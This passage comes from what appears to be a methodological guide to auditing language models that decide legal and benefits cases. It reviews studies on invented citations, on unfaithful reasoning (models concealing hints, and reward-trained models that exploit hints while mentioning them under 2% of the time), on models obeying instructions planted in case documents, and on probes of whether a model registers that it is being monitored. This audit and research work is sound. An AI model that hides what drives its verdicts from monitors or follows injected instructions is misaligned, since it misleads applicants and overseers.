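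The test needs two cases as well as two rules. Sadhu and colleagues earlier tried pairing a single case with one rule that permitted the conduct and one that prohibited it. A system could pass that test by noticing whether a rule sounds strict, without connecting it to the case. Crossing two cases with two rules prevents this because both rules sound equally strict.

Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 of these sets across eight areas of regulation. Llama-3.1-8B, answering in one word, did not get any set completely right. On a sample of 40 sets, the same model reasoned step by step before answering and got 74.4% completely right (95% confidence interval 59% to 85%). That percentage matches 29 out of 39, so one set appears to have dropped out. The step-by-step result comes from one prompt and a small sample, and the researchers claim only that it shows the test can be solved.

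It still matters for *Verdict Without the Rule*, which asked the same model, among others, for one-word answers. The low scores there may apply more to models that answer immediately than to language models in general. An auditor should test the system as the office runs it, including any reasoning before the verdict.

LPG-4B, a guard model built to read a list of the operator's own policies, can fail as well. In the August audit, researchers gave it 200 cases that broke a rule, listing the broken rule with four irrelevant ones, and it flagged 182. When they removed the broken rule, 44.5% of those 182 verdicts changed to "safe". When they replaced it with the matching rule that permitted the conduct, only 7.1% changed, about as many as when they shuffled the list. LPG-4B correctly identified the broken rule's position more than 90% of the time, but its verdicts hardly depended on whether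 that rule prohibited or permitted the conduct.

### Invented rules that contradict familiar law

A crossed test with plausible limits shows whether a model can use the supplied rule. It is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when the rule conflicts with something it learned in training, as happens after parliament amends a well-known law. An auditor can create that conflict by inventing a law that contradicts a real one. For example, the GDPR generally requires a company to report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours. The invented law might forbid reporting until 96 hours have passed, so that investigators can work undisturbed.

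| | Reports after 48 hours | Reports after 120 hours, without giving a reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, within 72 hours | compliant | violation |
| Invented law, not before 96 hours | violation | compliant |

A model that relies on its memory of the GDPR will give the first row's answers in both rows, so it will be right every time on the real law and wrong every time on the invented one. Guessing wouldn't produce this pattern, and a test that used only real law wouldn't reveal it.

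The auditor should set the prompt in a fictional country where the invented law is the only one that applies. Otherwise the model could reasonably treat the law as a misprint, and the test would measure its tolerance for strange instructions. It also helps to include a milder version, such as a 24-hour limit, which would make a company that reports after 48 hours late. If the model applies the 24-hour limit but not the ban on early reporting, it can follow a changed number but has trouble with rules that reverse the law's usual purpose.

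Newer models may well pass such a test. GPT-5.4 correctly judged all 68 cases under the invented spacecraft statute. No real law sets that statute's conditions, so the result is hard to explain unless the model's verdicts depended on the text it received. This is compatible with the low scores in *Verdict Without the Rule*, because the spacecraft test used a much stronger model, the complete rule and cases whose outcomes depended on the rule's exceptions.

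### Counting the right changes

Lawyers should decide the correct verdict for every combination of rule and case before anyone runs the model. The auditor can then report how often the model changed its verdict when the altered rule required it, and how often it kept its verdict when the alteration made no difference. If the income limit in the benefits rule rises from 2,000 to 2,200 euros, a household with 2,100 euros and no savings should become eligible, and the verdict for one with 1,800 euros should stay the same. A model that keeps both verdicts isn't applying the new limit, and neither is one that changes both, although it is reacting to the edit.

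Small changes to the rule, such as setting a new limit or removing only the disability exception, are also more informative than deleting the whole rule, because the question still has a definite answer. Without any rule, nobody can say whether the household with 14,000 euros in savings is eligible.

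## Testing whether the stated reasons match the decision

An auditor can alter rules and facts without reading a word of the model's reasons. But an applicant receives those reasons in a letter, and a caseworker may approve a verdict because they look sound, so the auditor also has to find out what they are worth. Suppose the model approves the household with 14,000 euros in savings and writes that section 7(3) of the benefits act lifts the savings limit because one member is disabled. (The section number is as fictional as the rule.) That sentence can fail in three ways:

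- Existence: the act has no section 7(3), or parliament had repealed it by the relevant date.
- Support: section 7(3) is in force but deals with something else, such as backdated payments.
- Dependence: section 7(3) does lift the limit, but the model would have approved the household without it.

A reader with a good law library can check whether a cited rule exists and whether it supports the verdict. Checking whether the verdict depended on that rule takes an experiment on the model, because the accuracy of the citation doesn't settle it. A model may quote the section containing the disability exception perfectly when the exception made no difference to its verdict, or get the section number wrong when the exception decided it.

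### Whether the cited law exists

Language models still invent case citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings that contained them. They also gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive versions of the model behind free ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations it produced. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only citations that match no real case or that belong to a case with another name, so they leave out real cases that the model described wrongly. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives readers more to check.

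*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models, without search tools, on nearly 24,000 tasks built from 1,000 American court opinions. When given a description of a dispute and asked for the authorities the court had relied on, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. That scoring is harsh, since a court's own list is rarely the only good one. It is more worrying that the models hardly ever abstained when they lacked the right answer. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case. Telling the models to say when they were uncertain made them abstain more often, but it didn't make their citations more correct.

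The same benchmark also tests how well models check citations that someone else has supplied, and scores ranged from 40 to 96. There is reason to be cautious about these scores. It seems unlikely that a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters knows more case law than Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet it scored 90.8 at verifying a cited case, while Claude scored 70.4.

A benefits office could have software look up every citation automatically, but the result then depends heavily on the index. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 Ukrainian legal questions to four commercial models and scored each answer as follows:

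grounding = citations found in the index / all citations in the answer

The index listed the statutes that Ukrainian courts had cited in their decisions. With an early version, built from about 467,000 citation records, the four models had average scores between 0.79 and 0.86, which made it look as if they had invented 15–21% of their citations. Ten weeks later, the index had grown to 331 million records, and the same answers scored between 0.989 and 0.999.

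The early index lacked many articles that courts seldom cite. If it held a random share p of the records, an article with k records in the full index would appear with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here p was about 0.0014, so an article with 1,000 records would have a 76% chance of appearing and one with 100 records only a 13% chance. One answer, from a fifth system that Ovcharov's company runs, scored zero even though it cited six consecutive articles of the Customs Code that were all real and relevant. The paper corrects its first version, which presented the low scores as a finding about the models.

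Only four citations failed the check against the full index. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193, and one was a real article that no decision in the index mentions. Ovcharov couldn't classify the last, Article 261 of the Labour Code, which parliament may have repealed. A list of articles that courts have cited doesn't show whether a missing article was repealed or invented. The free American database CourtListener has a similar gap, since it doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law. A benefits office therefore has to check each citation against the official text for the relevant date.

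### Whether the source supports the claim

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model. The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, ran them between March and May 2024, and scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

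Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI failed on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research failed on one in three. GPT-4, without a database, failed on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so its low failure rate partly reflects how few questions it answered fully.

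Many of the printed examples involve real cases, although Ovcharov, among others, quotes the 17–33% range as a rate of false citations. Lexis+ AI answered that a Missouri law makes unauthorized camping on state land an offence, citing a real Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck the law down. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the US Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, and in another answer it presented a defendant's argument as the court's conclusion. Checking that the cited cases exist would not catch these errors, because finding them requires reading the cases.

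LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with these results because the products appear to be older versions. That is a fair concern about the rates, but an office could still apply the scoring method to the current version of whichever tool it subscribes to.

Reading every cited source takes a lawyer's time, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether models can do this work. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 summaries of court holdings written by language models. In the test portion, GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, but 59% of the passages it flagged had no error. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 24% of the passages it flagged had no error.

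GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresented holdings and 53% of wrong page references. Wrong page references were therefore harder to detect than misrepresented holdings, probably because free databases often lack page numbers. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes misrepresentation as the hardest error to detect.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations were wrong. A rough calculation, which treats each flag as one citation, shows how much this matters:

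| Per 100 citations | GPT-5, correct flags | GPT-5, false alarms | Claude Code, correct flags | Claude Code, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 are wrong | 21 | 31 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 are wrong | 4 | 39 | 3 | 6 |

Either system could help a lawyer decide what to read first, but both miss errors, so neither could confirm that a document is free of them. A verdict also doesn't necessarily follow from a supporting source, though a logic solver can sometimes check whether it does.

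### Whether the reasons mention what changed the answer

A citation can pass every check so far and still have had no influence on the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a faithful explanation requires. Each stated step must affect the verdict, so reversing "one member is disabled" would change it. The verdict must also come from the stated steps, not from something else, such as the applicant's surname. The text must disclose every factor that made an important difference, but it needn't describe every calculation. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning, though they accept that a model can reason badly and report it truthfully.

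Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's stated reasons match its decision. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert prefers C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

In an early experiment from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in their prompts so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their explanations never mentioned it. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models before the answer, and the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Both studies tested old models, so neither is evidence about current ones.

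Reasoning models, which write at length before answering, have done better, though unevenly. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models on 498 exam questions and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

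Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. This matters particularly for refusal letters, because an applicant normally sees only the final answer, and a letter based on it may leave out an influence that the reasoning text disclosed. An auditor should therefore ask for both the reasoning text and the final answer.

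The laboratories' own findings on monitoring this text differ. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, whose work Young discusses, argue that reasoning text can be highly informative to a monitor even if it doesn't mirror the computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour the monitor is looking for. The Anthropic team found a case where that correlation largely failed. When training with rewards led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A monitor who reads the text may therefore catch some problems, but can't conclude that nothing is wrong because the text doesn't mention a problem.

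Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness. The results also depend on how mentions of the hint are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 changed answers and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A correct answer does not guarantee faithful reasons. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning texts on logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Of the 790 texts that led to a correct answer, the experts judged 185, or 23%, to be unfaithful. They couldn't observe the models' computation, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps or an argument built backwards from its conclusion. Their labels are therefore informed guesses, and none of the tasks involved law.

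### Swapping the authority

Unlike a hint, a cited legal authority should influence a model's decision. *Cited but Not Consulted*, by Saisab Sadhu, Shreeyans Arora and Pratinav Seth, tests whether it does. The researchers told seven open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on and end with a verdict. They then repeated the question with the same facts but a different authority.

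In the paper's example, prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without consent. The model is first asked whether the staff violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that attends to the article should answer yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3.

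The researchers used four datasets, with 30 cases per model in each condition:

| Dataset | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR, cases from the European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 for Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| SCOTUS, opinions of the US Supreme Court | The subject "criminal procedure" for "economic activity" | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI, confidentiality agreements | A duty to give notice of compelled disclosure for a ban on solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |
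| CaseHOLD, extracts from US decisions | The name of a cited precedent for "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7–100% of their answers. The researchers conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. That conclusion is sound, if only because the prompt told the models to name one, and they did so almost regardless of the case. The size of the gap between how often they named the correct authority and how often they changed their verdict means much less, because even a model that applied the law perfectly would not change its verdict every time.

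CaseHOLD provides the weakest evidence against the models. In each case, the model reads an extract from a decision and chooses which of five holdings belongs to the precedent the extract cites. The researchers changed only the precedent's name. If the surrounding text describes the legal point, a lawyer would choose the same holding whatever the precedent was called. The researchers acknowledge that the name may have been redundant.

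In the other datasets, the swap also changes the question. Whether prison staff violated a prisoner's privacy and whether they tortured him are separate questions, so asking both doesn't test whether a citation influenced one decision. The SCOTUS dataset is furthest from such a test, since the model only has to say whether an opinion belongs to a subject area, which isn't a legal authority.

To measure how much of the effect came from changing the prompt at all, the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. On the ECHR cases, this altered 13.8–23.3% of verdicts across five models. Swapping the article altered more verdicts for every model, so the article did have some influence. A placeholder authority with no legal standing gave less clear results, changing more verdicts than Article 3 did for two of the five models. That isn't necessarily a fault, because nobody can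 violate an article that doesn't exist, so a careful model should drop its findings of a violation.

Model size and legal training made no clear difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed 40.0% of its ECHR verdicts, well within the range of the smaller models, and 76.7% of its SCOTUS verdicts, the highest figure in the study. A model trained for legal reasoning, which the researchers could only approximate from published parts, changed 33.3% of its ECHR verdicts and 70.0% of its SCOTUS verdicts.

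With only 30 cases, all these numbers are rough. The 95% interval for Llama-3.1-8B's 58.6% runs from 41.4% to 75.9%. When the researchers compared six models in pairs on ECHR and SCOTUS, only one of the 30 differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The results also depend on the choice of articles, since the ECHR range rose to 46.4–65.5% when the researchers used Article 6, on fair trials, and Article 14, on discrimination.

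### Cases where the correct answers differ

The correct verdict can be the same under two authorities. If a state violated neither Article 8 nor Article 3, a model that answers "no violation" both times is correct, but the score counts it as insensitive to the authority. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on cases where the correct verdict differs between the two authorities.

| Model | ECHR, all cases | ECHR, answers differ | SCOTUS, all cases | SCOTUS, answers differ | ContractNLI, all cases | ContractNLI, answers differ |
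|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 48.1% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 51.9% | 30.0% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 51.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 21.4% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

These are the most useful numbers in the study because they show that the models often kept the same verdict, although the law required a different one in every case. The ContractNLI figures are based on no more than 12 cases per model, so 66.7% means eight changes out of 12.

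Even here, an unchanged verdict has two possible explanations. The model may have paid no attention to the authority, or it may have considered both authorities and got one of them wrong. Suppose a model is right with probability a on each question and its errors are unrelated. It then changes its verdict when it is right both times or wrong both times:

a² + (1 − a)²

A model that guesses (a = 0.5) changes half its verdicts. Gemma-3-12B was right on 83.3% of the original SCOTUS questions, which gives an expected rate of 0.69 + 0.03 = 72%. It changed 66.7%, so ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all the verdicts it failed to change. Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9% of the original ECHR questions, which gives an expected rate of 80%, but it changed only 48.1%, a shortfall that is harder to explain by ordinary mistakes. The comparison is approximate because the accuracy figures come from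 a different sample of cases.

An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the same question, such as "Is this household eligible?", while changing what the cited provision requires. If section 7(3) lifts the savings limit for disabled members in one version and for pensioners in the other, the household with 14,000 euros, a disabled member and no pensioners should qualify only under the first. Unlike a score for deleting the whole rule, this comparison shows whether the model's decision depends on the provision it cites.

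The study also found that models often follow instructions planted in case documents, so a model may give a persuasive explanation for a verdict that an outsider dictated.

### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

The researchers also wanted to know whether the models settled on a verdict before they had finished giving reasons. They used the logit lens, a technique that a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally turns its final activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to activations at other points, to see which answer they already favour:

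probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the vector of activations at the chosen point and norm rescales it. W is the model's own table for turning a vector into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers did this at the end of every sentence of reasoning and compared the probabilities of YES and NO. They counted a verdict as leading only if it scored at least 1.5 times as high as the alternative. With invented numbers, a contract case might look like this:

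```
after sentence    YES      NO       leading
1                 0.020    0.018    neither
2                 0.010    0.030    NO
3                 0.050    0.020    YES
4                 0.060    0.015    YES
5                 0.200    0.010    YES
```

The model commits at sentence 3 because YES stays ahead from that point on. If it mentions the contractual duty in sentence 1 and again in sentence 4, the researchers record that it returned to that authority after committing.

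This direct reading works for SCOTUS, ContractNLI and CaseHOLD, where the answer is a single token. "VIOLATION" splits into several tokens, so for the ECHR cases the researchers took the 200 most probable next tokens and counted words associated with a violation or with its absence. They then corrected for one set of words being more common than the other. The ECHR readings are therefore more heuristic.

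No model committed to a decision before it first named the authority, but the method could hardly have detected an earlier commitment. The models nearly always repeated the question in their opening sentence, and the first measurement came only at the end of that sentence.

After committing, the models named the authority again at rates ranging from 20.0% to 70.0% on ECHR and from 0% to 100% on SCOTUS. These rates didn't match how often their verdicts changed. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest rate of changed verdicts on SCOTUS but named the authority again in only 10.0% of cases. An auditor learns little from counting mentions, because a model can use an article without repeating its name or repeat the name without using the article.

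Comparing the verdict forming in a model's activations with the text it writes is still promising. In work that the paper cites, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models on seven general benchmarks and found that the answer in the activations matched the answer in the text on only 61.9% of reasoning steps. But reading activations this way shows only which answer they indicate at a given sentence. To find out what produced that answer, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens.

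### Judges also write their reasons afterwards

A lawyer might object that courts have never met this standard. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) how he brooded over a case until a hunch gave him the answer, and only then worked out how to justify it. An appeal court examines only the justification. On this view, an auditor should check that the authorities a model cites exist and support its conclusion, but should not examine the model's inner workings.

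The objection is largely right when someone reviews a single decision. The household with 14,000 euros and a disabled member qualifies under the benefits rule, and a letter can correctly explain why, however the model reached its decision. An applicant may still have a separate right to learn how an automated system reached its result, but the result isn't wrong just because the explanation came later.

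An audit, however, has to support predictions about cases that nobody has reviewed. Two models could both approve this household and send the same legally sound letter about the disability exception, even though one applies the exception and the other approves every application that contains the word "disabled". If the next household also has 14,000 euros in savings but writes that no member is disabled, the first model will refuse it and the second will approve it.

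A judge's opinion helps predict later rulings even if the judge wrote it to justify a hunch, because lawyers will quote it in the next case and the judge will have to follow it or explain why that case is different. A language model has no access to its earlier decision letters unless the operator puts them in the prompt, and even then the auditor has to test whether the model follows them.

An auditor can predict a system's decisions without relying on its stated reasons, by running many varied cases and counting the errors. This may be the better use of a limited budget. But the evidence then comes from the verdicts, so the operator can't also present the letters as proof that the system applies the rule.

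An auditor can test whether the model's reasons are useful by comparing two groups of reviewers. One group sees the facts, the verdict and the reasons, while the other sees only the facts and the verdict. Both groups then predict what the model will decide after a change to the case, for example after a disabled member of the household moves out. If the group that read the reasons predicts no better than the other, the reasons don't help people anticipate the model's decision in the next case.

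## Examining the computation inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights can examine its activations instead of relying on the reasons it writes. This may reveal, for example, whether a model that approves the household with 14,000 euros in savings applies the disability exception or approves any application that contains the word "disabled". Researchers have studied such questions in legal tasks by measuring how combinations of phrases affect a verdict, searching activations for a pattern that marks a case as compliant, and switching off neurons.

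### Splitting a verdict into combinations of phrases

If an auditor hides parts of a case from a model, the change in its verdict shows which phrases it responds to, alone or together. This requires a score v for the verdict. If the model gives "eligible" a probability p, a convenient score is the log-odds:

v = log(p / (1 − p))

The score is 0 when p is 50% and rises as the verdict becomes more likely. The table gives invented scores for two models, depending on which phrases about the household are available to each model.

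| Visible phrases | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Savings only | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Disabled member only | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.1 |

On the full case, both models score 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. The AND interaction of two phrases A and B measures what they add together, beyond what each adds alone:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

```
Model 1:   1.1 − (−2.0) − 1.2 + 1.0  =  2.9
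Model 2:   1.1 − (−2.0) − 4.1 + 1.0  =  0.0
```

In Model 1, the disability adds only 0.2 by itself but another 2.9 when the savings are too high, which is how an exception to the savings limit should work. In Model 2, it adds 3.1 whatever the savings are.

*Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to four open-weight models. Qwen2.5-14B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size are general-purpose, while SaulLM-7B was built for English legal text and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. The researchers took 100 cases from each of five legal datasets, and two senior legal experts picked ten phrases in each case. Each phrase can be visible or hidden, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations per case, and the method needs the model's score for all of them. To hide a phrase, the researchers replaced its tokens' vectors with a neutral vector they had found by training.

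They then computed an AND interaction for every group of phrases, using a longer version of the formula above. They also computed OR interactions, which add their effect when any phrase in the group is visible. Each score can be split between the two types in many ways, so they used an algorithm to find the split with the smallest total effect.

### Relevant, irrelevant and forbidden phrases

A list of interactions doesn't show whether the model used the right facts. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers therefore labelled the phrases. In one case, Andy and Bob deceive Charlie one morning and the three argue. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. Asked to judge Andy, SaulLM answers "assault", which the researchers count as correct. They labelled the ten phrases as follows:

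- Relevant phrases are direct reasons for the judgment: "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured".
- Irrelevant phrases are not: "morning" and "had an argument".
- Forbidden phrases should have no influence, because they describe what Bob did: "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death".

An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The researchers divide an OR interaction equally among its phrases and count only the relevant phrases' portions. The result is a single number:

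reliable share = total size of reliable effects / total size of all effects

The sizes are absolute values. In Andy's case, the reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. In SaulLM, "slightly injured" raised the score for "assault" by 0.47 and "bit" raised it by 0.33. But "with a shovel" raised it by 0.93 and "death" lowered it by 1.04, though both concern Bob.

Chen and colleagues present the average shares for all four models in a bar chart. They conclude that none of the models had enough reliable interactions and that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect. They discuss individual cases in detail only for SaulLM and BAI-Law, and the shares in those cases vary widely. In a case about a punch thrown during a fight, the share was 76.9% for SaulLM and 77.0% for BAI-Law.

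The labels can be disputed even in the simple cases the experts chose. Andy and Bob deceived Charlie together, and in many legal systems a person can be liable for what an accomplice does. A prosecutor might therefore not accept that Bob's shovel is forbidden evidence against Andy.

The effect of a single phrase is also easy to misread, because it compares the score when only that phrase is visible with the score when all ten are hidden. Someone who knew only that Bob had a shovel might well guess that the case was about an assault, so the figure of 0.93 partly reflects how SaulLM scores a case when most of the story is missing. An auditor can test whether the shovel influenced the judgment on the full case by removing that phrase alone and seeing whether the score for Andy changes.

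### What an exact fit proves

For every combination of visible phrases, the relevant interactions add up to the model's score. For Model 1, the starting score, the two single effects and the AND interaction give 1.0 − 3.0 + 0.2 + 2.9 = 1.1, the score for the full case. With only the savings visible, the sum is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, which also matches the model's score. Chen and colleagues treat this exact match as partial support for the view that the interactions are inference patterns the model uses.

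The match can't support that, because it holds for any numbers. Suppose we replace the four scores with die rolls of 1 for neither phrase, 4 for A, 2 for B and 6 for both. The single effects are then 3 and 1, the interaction is 6 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 1, and the sum is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, which again exactly matches the score for both phrases. The paper's general proof uses the same kind of algebra and doesn't depend on any fact about language models. With ten phrases, the method is almost certain to fit because it has 2,048 adjustable effects to reproduce 1,024 scores.

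The claim that a few interactions are enough to describe the model is more informative, since it wouldn't hold for random numbers. The researchers report that only about 0.5% of the interactions had a noticeable effect. In the case about the punch, SaulLM's 50 strongest effects had an average size of 0.078, and the remaining 1,998 had an average of 0.005. But the sizes of the 1,998 small effects total about 10, compared with 3.9 for the 50 strongest, so a description using only the strongest effects works only to the extent that the small ones cancel out.

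The mathematical guarantee of this simplicity also assumes, among other things, that the model becomes more confident as it receives more of the input. Taken literally, this assumption doesn't fit legal rules with exceptions, since revealing the household's savings should make "eligible" less likely.

One of the paper's examples shows that a high reliable share can hide a serious fault. Two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home. SaulLM answers "robbery" if Andy is a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" if he is a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's job shouldn't matter, yet more than 80% of the effects counted as reliable. This is partly because the definition allows a reliable AND interaction to include irrelevant phrases. The group "occupation, a day's work, belongings", for example, counted as reliable because it included the stolen belongings. Changing one word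 of the case and reading the new verdict revealed the fault more clearly than the reliable share did.

Chen and colleagues also found that the strongest interactions mostly involved few phrases, and that more than 60% of the effects cancelled out. They see this as a challenge to the view that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. However, their formula scores the judgment with no reasoning text between it and the case, so it can't show what a model does when it reasons first.

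Computation is another limit, since twenty phrases would require more than a million runs per case. The researchers reply that a phrase can be a whole sentence or paragraph and that 10 to 12 units are usually enough. This may be true of a short criminal case but less so of a tax file.

### What a probe detects

A probe looks for a piece of information in the activations themselves. The simplest type needs two groups of labelled cases, for example compliant and violating ones. The auditor runs the model on each case, records the activations at one layer after the last token, and averages them within each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the mean-difference direction:

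d = (average of compliant − average of violating) / length of that difference

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the compliant cases average (3, 1) and the violating ones average (0, −3), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). To score a new case, the auditor multiplies its activations by d, entry by entry, and adds the results. Activations of (2, 1) score 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and a higher score means the case looks more compliant.

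In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the August audit that also tested guard models, Sadhu and colleagues built such a probe from ten labelled pairs per domain. They used separate cases to choose the layer, set the threshold and run the final test. On Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 across the 20 regulatory domains, while a simple word count reached about 0.90 on the same dataset. The probe's accuracy stayed the same when the researchers deleted, shuffled or substituted the rules, because it detected a general sign of wrongdoing in the description of the case.

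The probe did somewhat better in one harder test. The researchers pooled 11 datasets on compliance and unsafe content, fitted the probe on ten and tested it on the one left out. When they left out the regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783, while a word-count classifier scored 0.523, close to guessing. But both averaged 0.728 over the 11 datasets, and the probe failed the researchers' preregistered criterion for beating simple baselines. A direction fitted only on unsafe content was no better than chance on compliance, and vice versa. An office that monitors compliance would have to fit its probe on compliance cases and reset the threshold for each domain.

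### Changing the rule and watching the activations

When a verdict stays the same after someone alters the rule, a probe might help explain why. The model may have registered the new rule without letting it affect the verdict, or it may never have registered the rule at all. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues fitted a compliance direction for each of the four general-purpose models they tested. They then deleted, swapped or negated the rule and measured how far the score along that direction moved, as a share of its average size with the original rule:

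| Model | Average shift in the compliance score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 22.9% |

Negating the rule moved the score least in every model, although negation should often reverse the verdict. The researchers take the shifts as a sign that the rule only weakly affects this direction. The rule could still be in another direction, in another layer or at the positions of its own tokens, so they don't claim that it is missing from the activations.

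The two-number example shows how that can happen. If altering the rule moves the activations from (2, 1) to (6, −2), a distance of 5 units, the probe's score is still 3.6 − 1.6 = 2.0 because the movement is at a right angle to d.

It's also unclear whether 12.8% or 22.9% is a small shift. The percentage is relative to the whole score, much of which may be common to compliant and violating cases. If compliant cases score 11 on average and violating ones 9, a 13% shift is more than 1 point, enough to take an average compliant case past the midpoint of 10. It would be more useful to compare the shift with the gap between the two groups, or with the shift that a harmless rewording of the rule causes. In the paper's illustration, swapping or negating the rule reversed a model's verdict while the score moved by no more than 7.9%, so either a small shift along this direction is enough to change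 a verdict, or the change happened somewhere else.

Sadhu and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of d to the activations while the model generates its verdict. They steered the two Llama models towards and away from "compliant", at two strengths in each direction. On cases whose verdicts had stayed the same under every alteration of the rule, the stronger push towards "compliant" changed Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 92.1% to 92.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 92.8% to 92.3%. No setting improved accuracy significantly. Steering away from "compliant" tended to lower accuracy, most of all on cases whose verdicts had changed under at least two alterations, where Llama-3.3-70B fell from 79.2% to 73.3%. The researchers call these individual results exploratory because they made 16 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

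This failure is unsurprising because steering adds the same vector to the activations in every case, whatever the rule requires. It can make a model more likely to answer "compliant" but can't make it apply the rule. The largest vector added was also only one unit long, which may be tiny compared with the activations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models lack the information needed to apply the rule.

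### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The model that approves every application containing the word "disabled" still processes the words "14,000 euros in savings", so a probe could probably detect high savings in its activations, even though savings don't affect its verdict. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

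A probe may also detect something simpler than its builder intended. *Probing is not enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a probe meant to detect whether a model had registered that it was being monitored. The probe kept working when the author deleted a random stretch of text from the prompt, but collapsed when the deleted text was a label identifying the user as a free-tier customer. It was detecting a cue in the input. Steering along the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour no more than steering along a random direction.

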